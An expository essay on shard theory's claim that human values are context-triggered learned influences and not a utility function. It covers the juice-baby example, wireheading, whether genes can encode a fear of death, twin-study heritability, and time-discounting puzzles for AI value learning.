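# Shard theory's claim that human values are contextual shards, not a utility function

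## What a shard is, shown by a baby who learns to want juice

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is an account of how people come to have values. It addresses a question from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. The question is whether what a person wants is one consistent thing that an AI could learn. Pope and Turner doubt it. On their account, a person's values are many learned influences on decisions, each active only in some situations, with no single scale of preference behind them.

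The usual candidate for the one consistent thing is a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. A consistent agent picks the option with the highest expected number, meaning the average over possible outcomes, with more likely outcomes counting for more. If a utility function gives 10 to drinking juice and 0 to going without, then a grab that succeeds half the time has an expected utility of 5. People suppose that an agent has such a function because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022) state it in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, under certain axioms of rationality, making decisions reduces to maximising the expectation of some utility function. The axioms require, for instance, that the agent can compare any two options and does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

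That is convenient for *value learning*, which means having an AI infer what people want from their choices, words or other evidence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes its main method, inverse reinforcement learning, as modeling the person as a learner with a reward function that represents how much they value each outcome. An AI that recovered this function could rank options the person had never faced. The same paper points out that a utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination *because* she wants to avoid the flu.

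*Shard Theory*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), starts from the brain. The posts about human values appeared between July and September, and the central one, by Pope and Turner, tries to explain how simple inborn rewards could produce something as complicated as what people care about. It uses *value* to mean a contextual influence on decision-making. Pope and Turner recognize that this definition is broad, since it covers the pull of a donut as well as care for a friend. Philosophers would more readily call such an influence a desire.

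### Three assumptions about the brain

The theory rests on three assumptions, all of which Pope and Turner consider fairly mainstream.

They assume, to begin with, that the cortex starts out locally random. Genes may settle which large regions connect to which, but the fine wiring within a region begins mostly as noise, and a child has to learn most of her circuits from scratch. Pope qualified this in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. Genes do specify some behaviour directly, he said, such as the heartbeat and probably the flinch away from pain, and infants' eyes tend to follow faces. What they mostly leave out is anything like an understanding of language. (The authors infer that genes cannot write a learned concept such as death into the brain, a claim that needs its own examination.)

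The brain also does *self-supervised learning*. It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, compares the prediction with what happens, and corrects itself. This produces a *world model*, the brain's learned picture of how things are and what will follow from an action.

Finally, the brain does *reinforcement learning*. Inborn *reward circuitry* responds to simple signals, such as sugar on the tongue, and triggers reinforcement. A process called *credit assignment* then determines which of the preceding thoughts and actions become more likely to recur in similar circumstances. Other things can also become reinforcing. For example, a dog that always hears a certain sound before a treat eventually finds the sound itself rewarding.

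Pope supported this picture partly by arguing that modern AI systems learn in much the same way and end up similar internally. He cited studies in which a simple mathematical transformation of a language model's internal activity predicted the recorded brain activity of people processing the same text. These studies are decent evidence that the brain relies heavily on prediction. They offer less support for two other ideas the theory depends on: that the cortex starts out random, and that reward shapes what people care about in the way the theory describes.

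In shard theory, *context* means the mental inputs that reach a circuit in the brain and determine whether it fires, not the outside situation. If two babies sit in identical rooms with a juice pouch behind them, but only one knows about the pouch, their contexts differ.

### From sugar to juice

Pope and Turner call their story about the baby "highly specific mechanistic speculation". Nobody watched these circuits form, so the story shows only how a value *could* form under the three assumptions.

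Suppose a baby's genes build one circuit that triggers reward when she is hungry and has sugar on her tongue. She happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip. The reward circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led up to the sip. After some repetitions she has a reflex, roughly "if a juice pouch is in the middle of my view, move my arm towards it". She has no real world model yet, so she can't act differently depending on whether there is juice behind her.

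Once her world model begins to form, she can represent a pouch that is within reach but out of sight. One day, with such a pouch behind her, she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, the old reflex takes over, she drinks, and the reward arrives. Credit assignment strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and it does so specifically for situations in which her world model has juice behind her. After enough repetitions, the belief that juice is behind her prompts her to turn round.

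Planning develops the same way. By predicting her own sensations, the baby has already learned what her movements tend to bring about. A rule such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it" therefore requires little beyond what she already knows, and it is reinforced when it leads to sugar. Other rewards have also taught her to turn towards friendly adults. If she turns to the juice, then to the adult, then back to the juice, she gets neither, so she learns to stick to one plan at a time.

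Pope and Turner describe the choice between plans as *bidding*. When the juice-related circuits are active, they raise the chance of plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and may lower the chance of plans that won't. Circuits that grew from smiles and cuddles raise the chance of other plans.

A *shard* is the set of influences on decisions that were learned from similar past reinforcement and that particular situations trigger. The juice-shard includes the grabbing reflex, turning around and the bit of planning. It affects decisions most in contexts like those in which it formed.

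Most shards are not subagents, according to the post, so their "bidding" does not imply a parliament of little people in the head. In a discussion below the post, one of its authors guessed that even the most sophisticated shards have no world model of their own and that all shards share one.

### Why the baby comes to want juice and not reward

Sugar reward built the juice-shard, but Pope and Turner argue that the baby doesn't end up wanting sugar reward, because credit assignment can only strengthen thoughts the baby had. The thoughts that led to the sip involved the concept of a juice pouch. The baby had no thought of the form "this will set off my sugar circuit, so do it." On AXRP, Pope compared reward to a chisel that shapes values and is not itself the thing valued.

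The standard test case is *wireheading*, which means stimulating one's own reward circuitry directly, for example with a wire in the brain. If the baby grows into a reflective adult who still likes juice and knows exactly what the wire would do, her world model predicts that with the wire in, she would get a lot of sugar reward but hardly bother to drink juice. The juice-shard responds to predicted juice, so it bids against the wire. Pope and Turner give the same explanation for why people would refuse a pill that made them slightly more comfortable with murder. People's present values respond to the murders in the predicted future.

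Whether a person comes to value pleasure itself depends largely on the order in which they learn concepts. If someone already has the concept of a pleasant feeling and takes a drug to get it, credit assignment can strengthen the thought of that feeling, and a shard could form around it. The authors claim only that people *usually* don't want to wirehead, which is about as much as the argument supports.

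It is also easy to take the refusal as evidence against utility functions, and it isn't. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets two kinds of agent side by side. One rates an action $a$ by the reward it expects to receive, the other by a utility function $u$ over states of the world:

$$\text{reward agent: } \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid a\,] \qquad\qquad \text{utility agent: } \mathbb{E}[\,u(s) \mid a\,]$$

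$\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid a\,]$ is the average that the agent expects, given its beliefs, if it takes action $a$; $s$ is the resulting state of the world and $r$ is the reward signal. The wire makes $r$ large, so the reward-maximiser takes it. The right-hand formula doesn't contain $r$, so if $u$ counts pouches of juice drunk, the utility agent turns down the wire for the same reason as the woman with the juice-shard. The juice story therefore distinguishes values from reward, but it doesn't settle whether values form a utility function. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* makes the same distinction when it criticises inverse reinforcement learning for conflating values with reward.

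### The child in the pond and the child far away

Pope and Turner admit that juice is hardly a typical human value, so they apply the same mechanism to valuing other people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, summarises the simplest case. When a friend smiles, the smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. This forms a friendship-shard, which pushes for more time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

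Pope and Turner apply shard theory to a moral example from the philosopher Peter Singer. You pass a pond where a small child is drowning, and you can easily save him at the cost of an expensive pair of shoes. Most people would wade in, yet few of them give the same sum to save a child in a distant country. Pope and Turner suggest that an inborn circuit might reward us when we see smiles, and that infants might have an inborn tendency to look at things with large eyes. Someone who comforts children, or helps a lost one find its parents at a fair, would then be rewarded repeatedly and develop a child-shard. Almost all of those rewards would come face to face, so the shard is strongly active when a child is in front of you, weaker when you merely know that a child exists, and weaker still when you know that people are suffering somewhere.

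To its credit, shard theory explains this with mechanisms it already had. But the fact was familiar beforehand, and the two children differ in more than visibility. At the pond, you can be sure your help will reach the child, and there may be nobody else to help. Someone who cared equally about both children might still treat the two cases differently for those reasons. To isolate the effect shard theory describes, one would have to vary only whether the child is visible.

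### What the theory rules out

Shard theory would explain nothing if it could fit any behaviour after the fact, so Pope and Turner test it on a made-up claim that people reliably become more timid and easier to sell things to when surrounded by tall sunflowers. They look for rewards in a normal life that could have built a sunflower-timidity-shard. Pleasant associations with sunflowers might have strengthened thoughts like "go and look at the sunflowers", but nothing they find would produce timidity. The theory therefore predicts no such shard, and as far as anyone knows, there isn't one.

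The exercise does show that the theory has some content, because it rules out shards that have no history of reinforcement. This constraint is weak, though, because nobody has a record of a person's rewards, and someone determined to explain a behavior can invent a history that fits. If the sunflower effect had turned out to be real, somebody would surely have said that people associate sunflowers with calm places, where they let their guard down. The theory also does not yet make quantitative predictions. The authors do not claim that it could have predicted how many people would obey in Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an authority figure told participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

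Fabien Roger raised a related objection in a comment. He compared the theory with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which in his sketch has one part that encodes the position, another that picks moves, and a "value head" trained by rewards to judge how good things look. To Roger, shard theory seems to replace the value head with a bunch of shards. But the value head is a neural network, and neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts anyway. He asked what shard theory predicts beyond "it's a neural network".

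The authors came closest to replying when another reader asked for a falsifiable prediction. One of them wrote that the best way to refute the theory is to disprove its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain does no reinforcement learning or that evolution equipped it broadly with ready-made modules. Since shards depend so heavily on each person's past rewards, the theory allows a wide range of values. Pope made a similar point on AXRP, saying that a theory that ruled out evil people would be wrong about people.

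This doesn't really answer Roger's objection, because a value head trained by reward satisfies much the same assumptions. Shard theory adds the claim that the learned values are divided internally into pieces with separate triggers. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) reaches the same point. Its author came to find it obvious that a trained agent might repeat behaviours that once earned reward without pursuing reward itself, but was still puzzled about why the behaviours should split into pieces.

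There is some evidence of splintering in an artificial agent. Researchers trained it to run through mazes in which the cheese was always towards the upper right. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the upper right. Pope reported that when Turner's group studied the agent in detail, they found two influences on its movements. It headed for the cheese when cheese was nearby and for the upper right otherwise. Knowing only that the agent was a neural network would not have led anyone to expect two influences instead of one, so this is the right kind of finding. But it comes from one kind of agent in one kind of maze, and Pope claimed only that the result is consistent with the theory.

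### Bids, grades and contexts

Pope and Turner say that a person's values are not a utility function because values push the person toward particular actions and vary with context. A utility function scores options, and it does so the same way in every context.

Grading assigns a number to an outcome. Bidding happens earlier and is messier, since it influences which plans come up at all. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a person who wants to get their mother out of a burning building. They first think of firefighters carrying her out. An explosion that threw her body clear would also get her out, but nobody thinks of that, so nobody has to grade it and mark it down. The person's values have already partly shaped which plans they imagine. Pope declined to say whether the same shard both suggests plans and judges them, because he saw no evidence either way.

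As a description of what goes on in a head, this is plausible. It does much less to show that no utility function fits the resulting choices. The authors give no formula for bidding, but on the simplest reading the bids add up. Write $b_i(c,x)$ for the bid of shard $i$ on plan $x$ in context $c$. The person then carries out whichever plan has the largest total

$$U(c,x)=\sum_i b_i(c,x).$$

In a fixed context, this process gives every plan a number, and the plan with the highest number wins. Someone who saw only the choices made in that context could not tell bidding from grading. The difference matters for explaining how a choice came about, or for predicting what would happen to it if one shard grew stronger.

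So the claim rests on context, but a function can describe context-dependent values too. *AI agents have contextual utility functions*, a 2026 essay that applies shard theory to AI, makes utility depend on both the state of the world and the context, and treats the ordinary utility function as the special case in which context makes no difference. Functions of this kind fit too much, because with enough contexts, one of them will match nearly any behaviour, however erratic. If there are three outcomes and each scores 0 or 1, there are $2^3=8$ ordinary utility functions. If the scores can also vary across four contexts, there are $2^{12}=4096$.

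Pope made the same complaint about utility functions in general. He said on AXRP that anything can count as maximising one, even a brick, whose "utility" is its compliance with the laws of physics. He also described a machine learning trick that replaces a neural network with an optimiser that has an explicit objective and produces exactly the same outputs. You learn no more about the network's preferences from that objective than from the network's raw weights.

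The claim that "there is no utility function behind a person's values" therefore cannot mean that no function fits those values. It is a substantive claim if it means that the brain doesn't contain or use such a function. It is also substantive if it means that no function that stays the same across contexts fits what people choose, provided that outcomes are described in an ordinary way, without including the context in them.

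"The shard theory of human values" uses shards to explain why moral theories keep running into counterexamples. "Maximise joy" sounds right until someone thinks of a case that activates a shard for something else, and there is no easy way to check every shard in advance. That is a fair account of why people cannot write their values down. But a person with a fixed and very complicated utility function would have the same trouble, since any short summary of it would fail somewhere.

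The juice case doesn't settle the matter either. Context both gives the baby information, as when she learns that there is juice behind her, and changes how strongly a shard bids. If only her information changes what she does, that is consistent with a constant utility function, because a baby who always valued juice at 10 would also turn round once she knew it was there. Evidence against a constant function would be a person who chooses differently on two occasions despite knowing the same facts and facing the same outcomes. The two children come close to this, but they differ in too many other ways. Choices between sums of money are a better test because it is easier to keep the outcomes the same.

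## Whether genes could write in a fear of death

If people were born with their basic values and only had to learn how to act on them, their choices could change with context while those values stayed constant. The fear of death looks like a good candidate for an inborn value, since nearly everyone has it and it plainly helps people survive. If genes put it into the brain, they might have put in other values too, and an AI could try to learn those inborn values instead of the shifting choices.

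In July 2022, two months before the main account of shard theory appeared, Turner argued that genes can't directly write in a fear of death. He reasoned that genes can't locate a learned concept in the brain because its place isn't fixed in advance, an obstacle he called *information inaccessibility*.

### A concept without an address

To fear death itself, and not only heights or loud noises, a person needs the concept of death. Children aren't born with this concept but learn it as part of their world model, probably in the cortex. If the cortex starts out locally random, the neurons that come to represent death will differ from child to child. Genes can specify a circuit that takes its input from predictable places, but they can't specify in advance which neurons will represent death. Turner therefore inferred that no inborn circuit detects thoughts of death and responds with fear.

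Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work gave shard theory much of its picture of the brain, made the same point with invented neuron numbers. Genes would have to connect, say, neurons 89,642 and 976,387 of the temporal lobe to the regions that produce fear. Most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the lobe, perhaps even to the millimetre, but probably not in the same individual neurons.

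Turner reached the argument through thinking about AI. Suppose someone wants to train an AI to value trees. Before training, they can't write a program that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form. He thinks the same problem applies to genes and a child's brain.

He accepts that genes influence what people fear, since they help to build the whole brain and therefore every concept in it. But he rules out a gene-built circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise, as well as similar circuits for being cheated, meeting someone of higher status or thinking about one's family. Genes could still build detectors that work on signals from the senses. For example, the cells that carry signals out of the retina sit in predictable places, so genes could wire a crude detector of cute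 faces to them and have it trigger reward.

Pope argued that genes don't need to supply a fear of death, because death is obviously bad given a person's other values. He wrote that he would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, though evolution never prepared him for that. In terms of the juice case, the juice-shard bids against any plan that ends in death because dead people drink no juice, and the friendship-shard bids against it because dead people see no friends. Pope added that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If the aversion were inborn, it should appear as soon as a child grasps the concept.

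This account explains well why people avoid dying, but less well why someone lies awake dreading a death that is decades away and no plan can prevent. Like the refusal to wirehead, it is also just as compatible with a utility function as with shards.

### People born blind

Turner considered one way genes might still be able to write in a fear of death. Concepts may form in a predictable arrangement. Everyone learns to detect edges in one area and shapes in another, so the concept of a person might reliably form at a certain position relative to both. Genes could then build a circuit that checks that position.

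He replied that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else. The circuit would check the wrong place, and they would lose whatever it contributes to caring about others. But they care about others as much as anyone does, so the circuit either doesn't matter much or doesn't exist.

Turner thought this argument was decisive. A reader disagreed, because nobody knows how differences in the brain's physical layout relate to the computation it performs. Even if the argument works, it only excludes circuits that rely on a concept being in a fixed place. A circuit that identified the concept of a person another way, such as by what the neurons respond to, could work in a blind person too.

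Turner acknowledged that other designs were possible, but at first he gave such a workaround less than a 4% chance. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, after reading about an old dispute over whether chicks peck by instinct. A critic of the instinct view had cited research that traced the pecking to movements inside the egg.

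In October 2024 Turner raised the figure substantially, to 30%, because of *gradient routing*, a way of training a neural network so that what it learns from certain data ends up in a chosen part of the network. If development can similarly steer some kinds of learning into particular regions of the brain, a concept's location is more predictable, which weakens the argument's most important premise. Turner said this seemed possible, but that it was unclear whether genes do it.

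The original essay also laid out three possibilities, at least one of which must hold:

- It is possible to find learned concepts in a mind, and human genes already provide a way.
- Human genes provide a way, but nobody could copy it in an AI.
- Genes have no direct access to most of the interesting things people think about.

Turner favoured the last possibility. He found it encouraging for AI alignment because people reliably come to care about dogs, food and family. If simple rewards can produce such care without access to the concepts, engineers might manage something similar. But the possibilities can overlap, and one reader thought that genes reach some concepts through rough stand-ins and never reach others.

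### Finding a concept by what it goes with

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument leaves out most of evolutionary history. Long before animals had a cortex, inherited circuits regulated their hunger, mating and responses to danger. On his account, the cortex evolved with connections to these older circuits, largely through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. As the cortex learns to predict signals from the body, its concepts become tied to those signals. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon then sets off bodily fear, and the brain plans to avoid that state. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits but asked for evidence that they give genes any influence over abstract concepts.

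Jacob Cannell proposed that genes build a crude detector that only has to be good enough early in life. For example, a newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays close. Normally that is its mother, and while the chick follows her, its brain learns to recognise her in detail. The learned circuit then takes over from the crude one. Because the first detector is crude, a chick may instead imprint on a human or even a glider. Cannell didn't think the fear of death needed such a detector. He thought it followed from a general drive to keep one's options open, because death removes all of them.

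Pope and Turner replied that imprinting depends on things the chick can see, and that they had never denied genes access to the senses. The crude detector does depend on what the chick can see, but the older chick follows its own mother, whom it recognises by what it has learned. The genes have in effect attached a motive to a learned concept without specifying where in the brain that concept would form.

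Death is harder for genes to specify this way because it has no characteristic look or sound. One reader suggested that genes could specify it through its associations, since it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves those who die unable to act. Turner answered that most of these are also learned concepts, so genes would have the same difficulty specifying them.

### Miller's evidence from twins

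Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, published a long critique of shard theory in October 2022. He called it a relatively "Blank Slate" view of human values and said that behaviour genetics contradicts it. He also thought that Turner's argument proved too much, because genes cannot scan a finished spine or heart either, yet they build both. Pope replied that the difficulty is specific to learned concepts. He said that a heart and its connecting vessels grow according to the same developmental plan, whereas a concept of death depends on what the child hears and sees.

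Much of Miller's case is statistical. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis that covered 17,804 traits from 2,748 papers and more than 14 million twin pairs. Average heritability was 49%, and the figure for social values was lower, at about 30%. Bioscience Technology's *In-Depth Look at History’s Largest Genetic Twin Study* (2015) describes the analysis as the largest in the field. Miller put the heritability of personality at about 40%. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* reports the same figure from a meta-analysis of over 100,000 participants, and notes that twin studies tend to give higher estimates than family or adoption studies.

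*Heritability*, as *Personality Genomics* defines it, is the extent to which individual differences in a trait go with genetic differences within a population. Twin researchers divide the variance of a trait, $V_P$, into a genetic part, a part due to the environment that twins share, and a remainder that includes chance and measurement error:

$$V_P = V_A + V_C + V_E, \qquad h^2 = \frac{V_A}{V_P}, \qquad c^2 = \frac{V_C}{V_P}.$$

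Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variation. The correlation between identical twins should therefore be $r_{MZ} = h^2 + c^2$, and between fraternal twins $r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}).$$

If identical twins correlate at 0.6 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.4, the trait's heritability is 0.4 and the shared environment accounts for 0.2. The calculation needs several assumptions, which *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* sets out. One is that identical twins don't experience a more similar environment than fraternal twins. If parents treat identical twins more alike and this affects the trait, the formula counts the effect as genetic.

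Heritability doesn't measure how directly genes produce a trait. Turkheimer (2015), in *The Heritability of Everything*, pointed out that having two arms has a heritability of 0. Genes build arms, but they explain almost none of the differences in how many arms people have. By the same reasoning, if genes wired an identical fear of death into everyone, its heritability would be 0. Turkheimer also expected genetically similar people to be more alike in their enthusiasm for beach volleyball, even without genes for volleyball. A value's heritability therefore doesn't indicate whether the value is inborn or learned.

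Pope replied to Miller that his own rough prior was that genes explain about 50% of the variance in a trait, including values. Shard theory is a claim about how genes influence values. It doesn't predict how large that influence is, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing, suggested that values could be heritable because people inherit somewhat different reward functions, which lead them to learn different things. He also thought the word "values" was causing confusion, since shard theory uses it for what he would call "desires". He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and there obviously aren't 5,000 genes for them, though there may well be genes that affect taste or a sense of beauty. The values Miller calls heritable are mostly broad dispositions, such as political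 outlook or openness to new experience, so they can be heritable while each particular desire is learned.

Miller also argued that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up. The heritability of intelligence instead rises, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Byrnes found that unsurprising. Suppose Alice has a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. As a sheltered child she never meets them, but as an adult she probably will, and then they stick. Miller's own evidence is also mixed, because one of the reviews he cited found that the heritability of personality, which is closer to values than intelligence is, declines slightly with age.

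The twin studies count somewhat against shard theory, which relies heavily on each person's history of rewards. Children raised together share much of that history, yet Miller described the effect of the shared environment as typically negligible. That slightly understates the effect, since *Missing compared to what?* gives the average from the 2015 analysis as 0.17, but this is still much less than the genetic share. Shard theorists can answer that the important rewards differ even between siblings, or that inborn reward circuitry varies more than their examples suggest. Both are possible, but each makes it easier for the theory to fit whatever researchers find.

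Pope also argued that most of the brain must be learned because the genome is too small to specify it. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the brain has around 100 trillion synapses. Turner himself doubted this inference, because a short program can produce a long output. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, agree that the genome is far too small to specify an arbitrary brain circuit. But they start from the fact that animals are born with extensive abilities, which means compact rules can build a great deal.

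### How inborn circuits might produce compassion

Byrnes has since tried to work out how a reward function could attach to learned concepts. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and an inborn "Steering Subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Byrnes's simplest example is fear of spiders. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to skittering shapes, makes the person jittery and pulls their attention to the spider. Another circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, learns which thoughts are active when the jitters come. Later, just hearing that a spider is behind them is enough to set off the reaction. Genes don't have to specify where in the brain the concept of a spider will be, because the predictor finds it from its activity at the time of the jitters.

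To explain compassion, Byrnes proposes inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people. When one fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be the other person's. That person's pleasure is rewarding if the brain has marked them as a friend and unpleasant if it has marked them as an enemy. Turner's argument from blindness doesn't count against this proposal, because voices and touch can also trigger the process.

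Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors, but much less confident about the compassion circuit. He notes that rats free trapped companions only when they are on friendly terms with them, but grants that a simpler mechanism, such as a reward for hearing happy squeaks, could explain why rats help each other. He developed the idea in two essays of November 2025, *Social drives 1*, on sympathy, and *Social drives 2*, on approval and status. He still calls the May 2026 version of the main paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a sketch.

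If Byrnes is right, Turner's conclusion is too strong. Genes still contain no detector for the concept of another person, but they can make it very likely that a child who learns the concept will attach certain feelings to it. Whether to call this genetic influence direct or indirect is partly a question of terminology, as Ngo remarked about the original essay.

### What genes could reveal about a true preference

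Miller hoped that AI systems would one day use people's genomes to predict their values. If someone's stated values differed sharply from the prediction, he suggested, they might have risen above their inherited tendencies, or a lifetime of propaganda might have led them away from their real preferences.

The prediction would be weak. According to *Personality Genomics*, the common genetic variants that large studies measure account for about 5% to 15% of the variation in personality traits, with a median of about 10%. For a trait at the median, even a perfect score built from those variants would correlate with the trait at only about $\sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.32$. A better score still wouldn't settle which values were the real ones, since Miller gives two readings of the same mismatch.

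If Turner's argument holds even in its softened form, the genes contain no list of values for an AI to read, so it would have to learn what a person wants from the person. But learned values can still be coherent. Most people learn to compare lengths, for example, and their comparisons are rarely circular. And inborn values can conflict. In Byrnes's proposal, the same inborn circuit makes a person want Ahmed to be happy when Ahmed is a friend and unhappy when he is an enemy. Knowing where a person's values came from therefore doesn't settle whether they fit together, which we can only learn from the person's choices.

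## What an AI could infer from a choice between $500 and $505

Many people choose $500 today over $505 tomorrow, and many choose $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365 days. Pope and Turner use these choices to question whether people really have the time preference that their choices suggest.

A common standard of rationality requires people to discount the future at a constant rate. Callender (2022) gives the example of a sweet that is worth half as much tomorrow as today. It should then be worth a quarter as much the day after. This is *exponential discounting*. If value is proportional to money and *d* is the daily discount factor, the two choices require

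$$500 > 505\,d \;\Rightarrow\; d < \tfrac{500}{505} \approx 0.990$$

$$505\,d^{366} > 500\,d^{365} \;\Rightarrow\; d > \tfrac{500}{505}$$

No value of *d* satisfies both.

Researchers in value learning usually allow for some error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice *c* rises with its expected utility:

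$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks the better option. A constant discount factor still fails, because the better option is always more likely to be chosen. Someone who discounts steeply enough to prefer $500 today should also lean towards the $500 a year from now, if only slightly.

### Three models that fit the same two choices

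The usual alternative is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides an amount by 1 + *kt*, where *t* is the delay in days. Value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that this describes people better than a constant rate does. With *k* = 0.02 per day, hyperbolic discounting fits both choices.

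A toy model in the spirit of shard theory also fits these choices. It is only an illustration, since Pope and Turner give no such formula. Suppose the person doesn't discount at all, but money available today activates a shard whose bid is worth an extra $10. Then $500 today counts as $510, so the person chooses it over $505 later. When the payments are a year away, the shard is inactive and the person chooses the $505.

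Ordinary doubt would also produce these choices. Suppose the person has no such shard but thinks there is a 2% chance that any promised payment will never arrive. Then $505 tomorrow is worth about $494.90 to them, so they take $500 now. When both payments are a year away, both are equally doubtful, so the person chooses the larger one.

| Model | Today or tomorrow | In 365 or 366 days | In 5 or 6 days |
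|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting, *k* = 0.02 | $500 (500 against 495.1) | $505 (60.2 against 60.7) | $500 (454.5 against 450.9) |
| $10 bonus for money today | $500 (510 against 505) | $505 (500 against 505) | $505 (500 against 505) |
| 2% doubt about promises | $500 (500 against 494.9) | $505 (490 against 494.9) | $505 (490 against 494.9) |

An AI that had seen only the original two choices could not tell these models apart, but they predict different choices between $500 in 5 days and $505 in 6. If the AI assumed hyperbolic discounting, it would take the $500 on the person's behalf, but a person with the $10 bonus would have wanted the $505.

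Five dollars hardly matters, but the same formula applies to larger sums. With *k* = 0.02, money a year away is worth about 12% of its face value, so an AI managing the person's savings would take $100 today over $800 in a year. The person with the bonus compares 110 with 800 and waits. A smaller *k* doesn't help much, because *k* must exceed 0.01 to explain the first choice, and even at 0.01 money a year away is worth less than 22 cents on the dollar.

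Pope and Turner warn about this kind of mistake. Discounting may be only a curve that summarises people's choices without describing anything their brains do. If so, an AI that assumes people really discount will extend the curve to cases where it doesn't hold. Pope and Turner admit that they can't fully explain the $500 case. Perhaps a lifetime of immediate rewards makes money today more tempting, but, as with the sunflowers, it is easy to invent a history after the fact.

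The two choices don't rule out a utility function either. They involve four different outcomes, and a single function can rank $500 today above $505 tomorrow while ranking the payments a year away the other way round. To show a contradiction, someone would have to offer the same two payments again after 365 days, when they are due that day and the next, and see the person switch to the $500. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people plan to wait while both rewards are distant, then switch as the earlier one comes close. If they have learned nothing new in between, no fixed ranking of the payments fits both decisions. Experimenters have to make the later payment as trustworthy as the earlier one, since doubt could otherwise explain the switch.

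### The gym and the sweets aisle

If someone plans to wait for the $505 but takes the $500 when the day comes, it isn't obvious which decision shows what they really want. The plan looks more considered, but it was also easier to make before they could take the $500.

Skalse and Abate construct a case with the same structure. A woman can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1, exercise at a cost of 16 and later enjoy a benefit of 30. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing by 1 + *t*, with each step taking one unit of time. Before she buys the membership, and again once she has it, the whole plan is worth

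$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1, \qquad\qquad -16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1.$$

Going home is worth 0, so she buys the membership and then goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. For any other kind, Skalse and Abate show that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough about a person's rewards to identify the best policy, even from unlimited data. "Best" is also ambiguous to begin with, because it could mean best by her judgement before she bought the membership or after.

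People often anticipate such reversals. Pope and Turner describe a shopper who stays out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. If the shopper simply weighed sweets against health, walking past the sweets would not affect whether they bought any. On the shard account, seeing sweets strongly activates a sweets-shard. At the entrance, other shards have more influence and lead the shopper to take a route that keeps the sweets out of view.

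Hyperbolic discounting can explain the detour too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) compares two people on their way to a vegetarian café. The short route passes a donut shop. Alice doesn't foresee that she will want to stop once the donuts are close, so she takes the short route and gives in. Beth foresees the temptation and goes the long way round to avoid it. The shopper might have taken the detour for the same reason.

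A screen in front of the sweets would help separate the explanations. It wouldn't change how long she had to wait to eat one, so discounting gives her no reason to change her route. If seeing the sweets activates the shard, she should be more willing to use the aisle.

### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

An AI might hope to settle such cases by watching for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this isn't enough. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. Even an AI that knows exactly what the person would do in every situation knows only the result, $p(R)$. For any $R$ whatever, there is some planner that produces the same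 behaviour. Three of the pairs that always fit are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the worst option.

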